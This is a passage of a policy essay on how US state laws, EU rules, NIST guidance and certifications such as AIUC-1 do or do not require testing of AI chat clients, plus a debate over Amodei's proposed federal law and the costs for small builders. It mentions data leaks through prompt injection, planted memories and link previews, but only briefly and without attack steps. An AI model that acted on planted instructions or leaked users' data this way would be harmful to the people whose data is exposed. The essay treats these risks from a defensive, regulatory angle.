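A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. According to ZwillGen, the report includes the model's intended uses and the kinds of output it produces, and some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework. Morrison Foerster (2025) explains that they must review it at least once a year and normally send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of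 models every three months.

The assessments concern catastrophic risk. To qualify, according to Goodwin (2025), a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A data leak in a chat client would almost never reach that threshold. A transparency report can therefore comply with the law and still contain nothing about the features that caused the leaks in ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude Cowork.

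New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in early 2026, it closely resembles California's law. Both apply to developers of frontier models, but New York requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the two with a similar Illinois law as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these laws gives an operator in New York a new right to obtain test results from the builder of a client application.

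### A new memory on an unchanged model

Suppose a builder adds memory to its client in January 2027 and keeps the same model. Planted memories can now affect later conversations, so the old test results no longer cover the product. Rules differ on whether anyone must repeat the assessment.

| Rule | Status in January 2027 | Does the new memory require a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code's safety chapter | Voluntary | Only if it materially weakens the case for accepting a systemic risk |
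| EU duties for high-risk systems | Not yet in force | Yes, once they apply, if the first assessment didn't foresee the change and it affects compliance |
| GDPR | In force | The operator must review its impact assessment, if it needed one, when the risk changes |
| SB 53 | In force | Probably not |
| RAISE Act | In force | Probably not |

The Code comes closer to requiring one than its entry suggests. Its examples of changes that may call for an updated risk report include access to additional tools and a material change in how people integrate the model into systems. Signatories also run lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life, according to Kennedys. But the Code binds the model's developer, which may never learn of a feature that an independent builder has added. The Code works better when one company makes both the model and the client, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

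SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". The words refer to a version of the model, and memory stores text outside the model, so the natural reading is that adding memory doesn't count. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, large developers must also write and follow a safety framework. If a developer promised in its framework to run new tests before giving a model long-term memory, the state could still hold it to that promise. But developers write their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to promise less.

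California could give clearer guidance. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 matter for the rest of the United States and other countries.

The EU's high-risk rules fit this problem best, because they make the builder responsible for substantial changes to the system, whichever company trained the model. However, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply can remain outside them until its design changes significantly. A builder that wanted to delay an assessment would therefore have a reason to call the new memory a minor update. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes how the Omnibus clarified who benefits from this grace period.

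The GDPR is the only law in the table that could require a review in January 2027, and it could require one only from the operator. A careful operator would ask the builder for results from tests that span several sessions, but the builder might reply that it had never run any.

### Standards and certificates

Standards can cover products directly. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes much of the guidance that companies use. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and covers the whole life of an AI system, including its use. In 2025, NIST began developing sets of security controls for AI systems, including separate sets for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents against threats such as indirect prompt injection, and in February it launched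 an initiative on standards for agents.

NIST's guidance rightly addresses the whole agent, including its tools and permissions as well as the model. But private companies don't have to follow it, and a list of controls doesn't show that a particular client has them. An operator could use the guidance to write questions for a builder and make some of the controls a condition of the contract.

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company under which companies can have their AI agents certified. It covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. At least every three months, outside testers must check a certified company's agent for vulnerability to attacks, harmful or invented answers, and unsafe tool calls. These tests are much closer to what the charity needs than a system card is, because the testers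 examine an agent that a company is selling.

Three months is still a long time for a client that changes every week. If a builder adds link previews the day after a test, data could leak through an untested feature while the certificate stays valid until the next test. An operator should ask which version the testers used, which features were on, and whether the attackers could adapt. It also helps to know who pays for the tests, because an insurer has a good reason to find expensive failures, while a certification business needs customers who pass.

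Some certificates cover an organisation rather than its product. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a voluntary international standard for how a company manages AI. A certificate under this standard shows that an auditor checked the company's procedures for identifying and handling risks. This is useful background on a builder, but it can't show whether the builder's phone app loads images from outside servers.

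### Amodei's proposal and the objection to it

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a US federal law that would make some testing compulsory. Its five elements are risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and slower development at the frontier.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the exact wording of the proposed requirements at length, and that wording is about models. Companies would complete a risk assessment whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models. Embedded evaluators would have roughly an employee's access and would check whether a company's risk controls were adequate and worked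 as described.

The last of these could apply to some products. An evaluator inside OpenAI could notice that a new ChatGPT app lacked a check on image addresses, if the law treated that check as a risk control. But the proposed wording doesn't require a new assessment when a company adds a feature to a client, or if Anthropic releases another product like Claude Cowork on an existing model. The quoted principles also don't mention independent builders.

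David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" (rules that protect established companies from competition). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models. He says the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that companies use. Sacks also objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations because it could impose costs on smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

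The objection about fixed costs is reasonable, but whom it affects depends on details the proposal leaves open. A builder that sends text to someone else's model trains nothing, so rules for frontier models would cost it little directly. The effect on a small company that adapts a large open model is less certain. Its own training may take very little computing power, and it would be above the threshold only if the law also counted the power used to train the original model. A law could protect such companies by counting only the power they use themselves. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

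Anthropic would benefit if the costs of regulation kept competitors out, so its support for regulation doesn't show whether the rules are in the public interest. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replied to an earlier version of this criticism by arguing that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

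Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Product liability would apply to clients more directly than Amodei's plan, because liability attaches to the product that caused the harm. The EU's new product liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require an injured person to prove negligence. The builder could be liable for the client, and the developer for a defective model inside it. The rules mainly cover injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted private data, so a leak that exposes a person's letters without destroying them would usually be a matter for the GDPR.

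Amodei wants liability as well as regulation. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI law, and that responsibility should be divided according to fault. He also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, so a state could still add rules for clients. Dividing responsibility by fault would suit the three-company case if someone kept the evidence. Without the model's output, the client's settings and a record of outgoing requests, a court could find it very hard to tell whether the builder or the operator was careless. Liability also comes after the harm, and many people whose data leaks never find out.

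### Who should pay for the tests

Neither Amodei's plan nor the state laws settle whether small builders should have to test their clients. Under the earlier assumptions, writing a product's safety case takes four person-months and each compatibility check takes a week. A five-person company that checked its client every month would spend seven person-months on this work in the first year, or about 12% of its working time, compared with about 0.06% for a company with 1,000 employees. Small builders also have less influence over the developer, so they may have to test again whenever a new model version arrives, whether or not they wanted the update.

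If 200 builders use the same model, it would be wasteful for each of them to measure its basic resistance to prompt injection. The developer can measure it once and publish the results with the test conditions. This is the best argument for placing most duties on developers. Lawmakers have started with developers for this reason, and because there are few of them and they have the money.

The developer can't test a memory feature it has never seen or change what another company's app loads. The builder can turn off link previews in its bot's messages, for example, but the developer can't find out by testing whether it has. Even small builders may handle very sensitive data, because their customers can include clinics, law firms and housing charities.

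A fair duty would therefore depend on what the client can access. A builder whose bot has no memory, tools or private data might only need to state the model version and keep those features off. A builder that adds memory and connected accounts would have to test them before release and after relevant changes, and give operators the results. Sending a harmless link through each app and checking a server log would probably take hours. Testing against an adaptive attacker takes much more work, and a law could require it only for clients with all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

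The operator would still have work to do, because only it knows which staff can see which files and which letters come from strangers. It can't reasonably prove that the builder's sandbox works, but it can give the client less access until the builder has proved it does.
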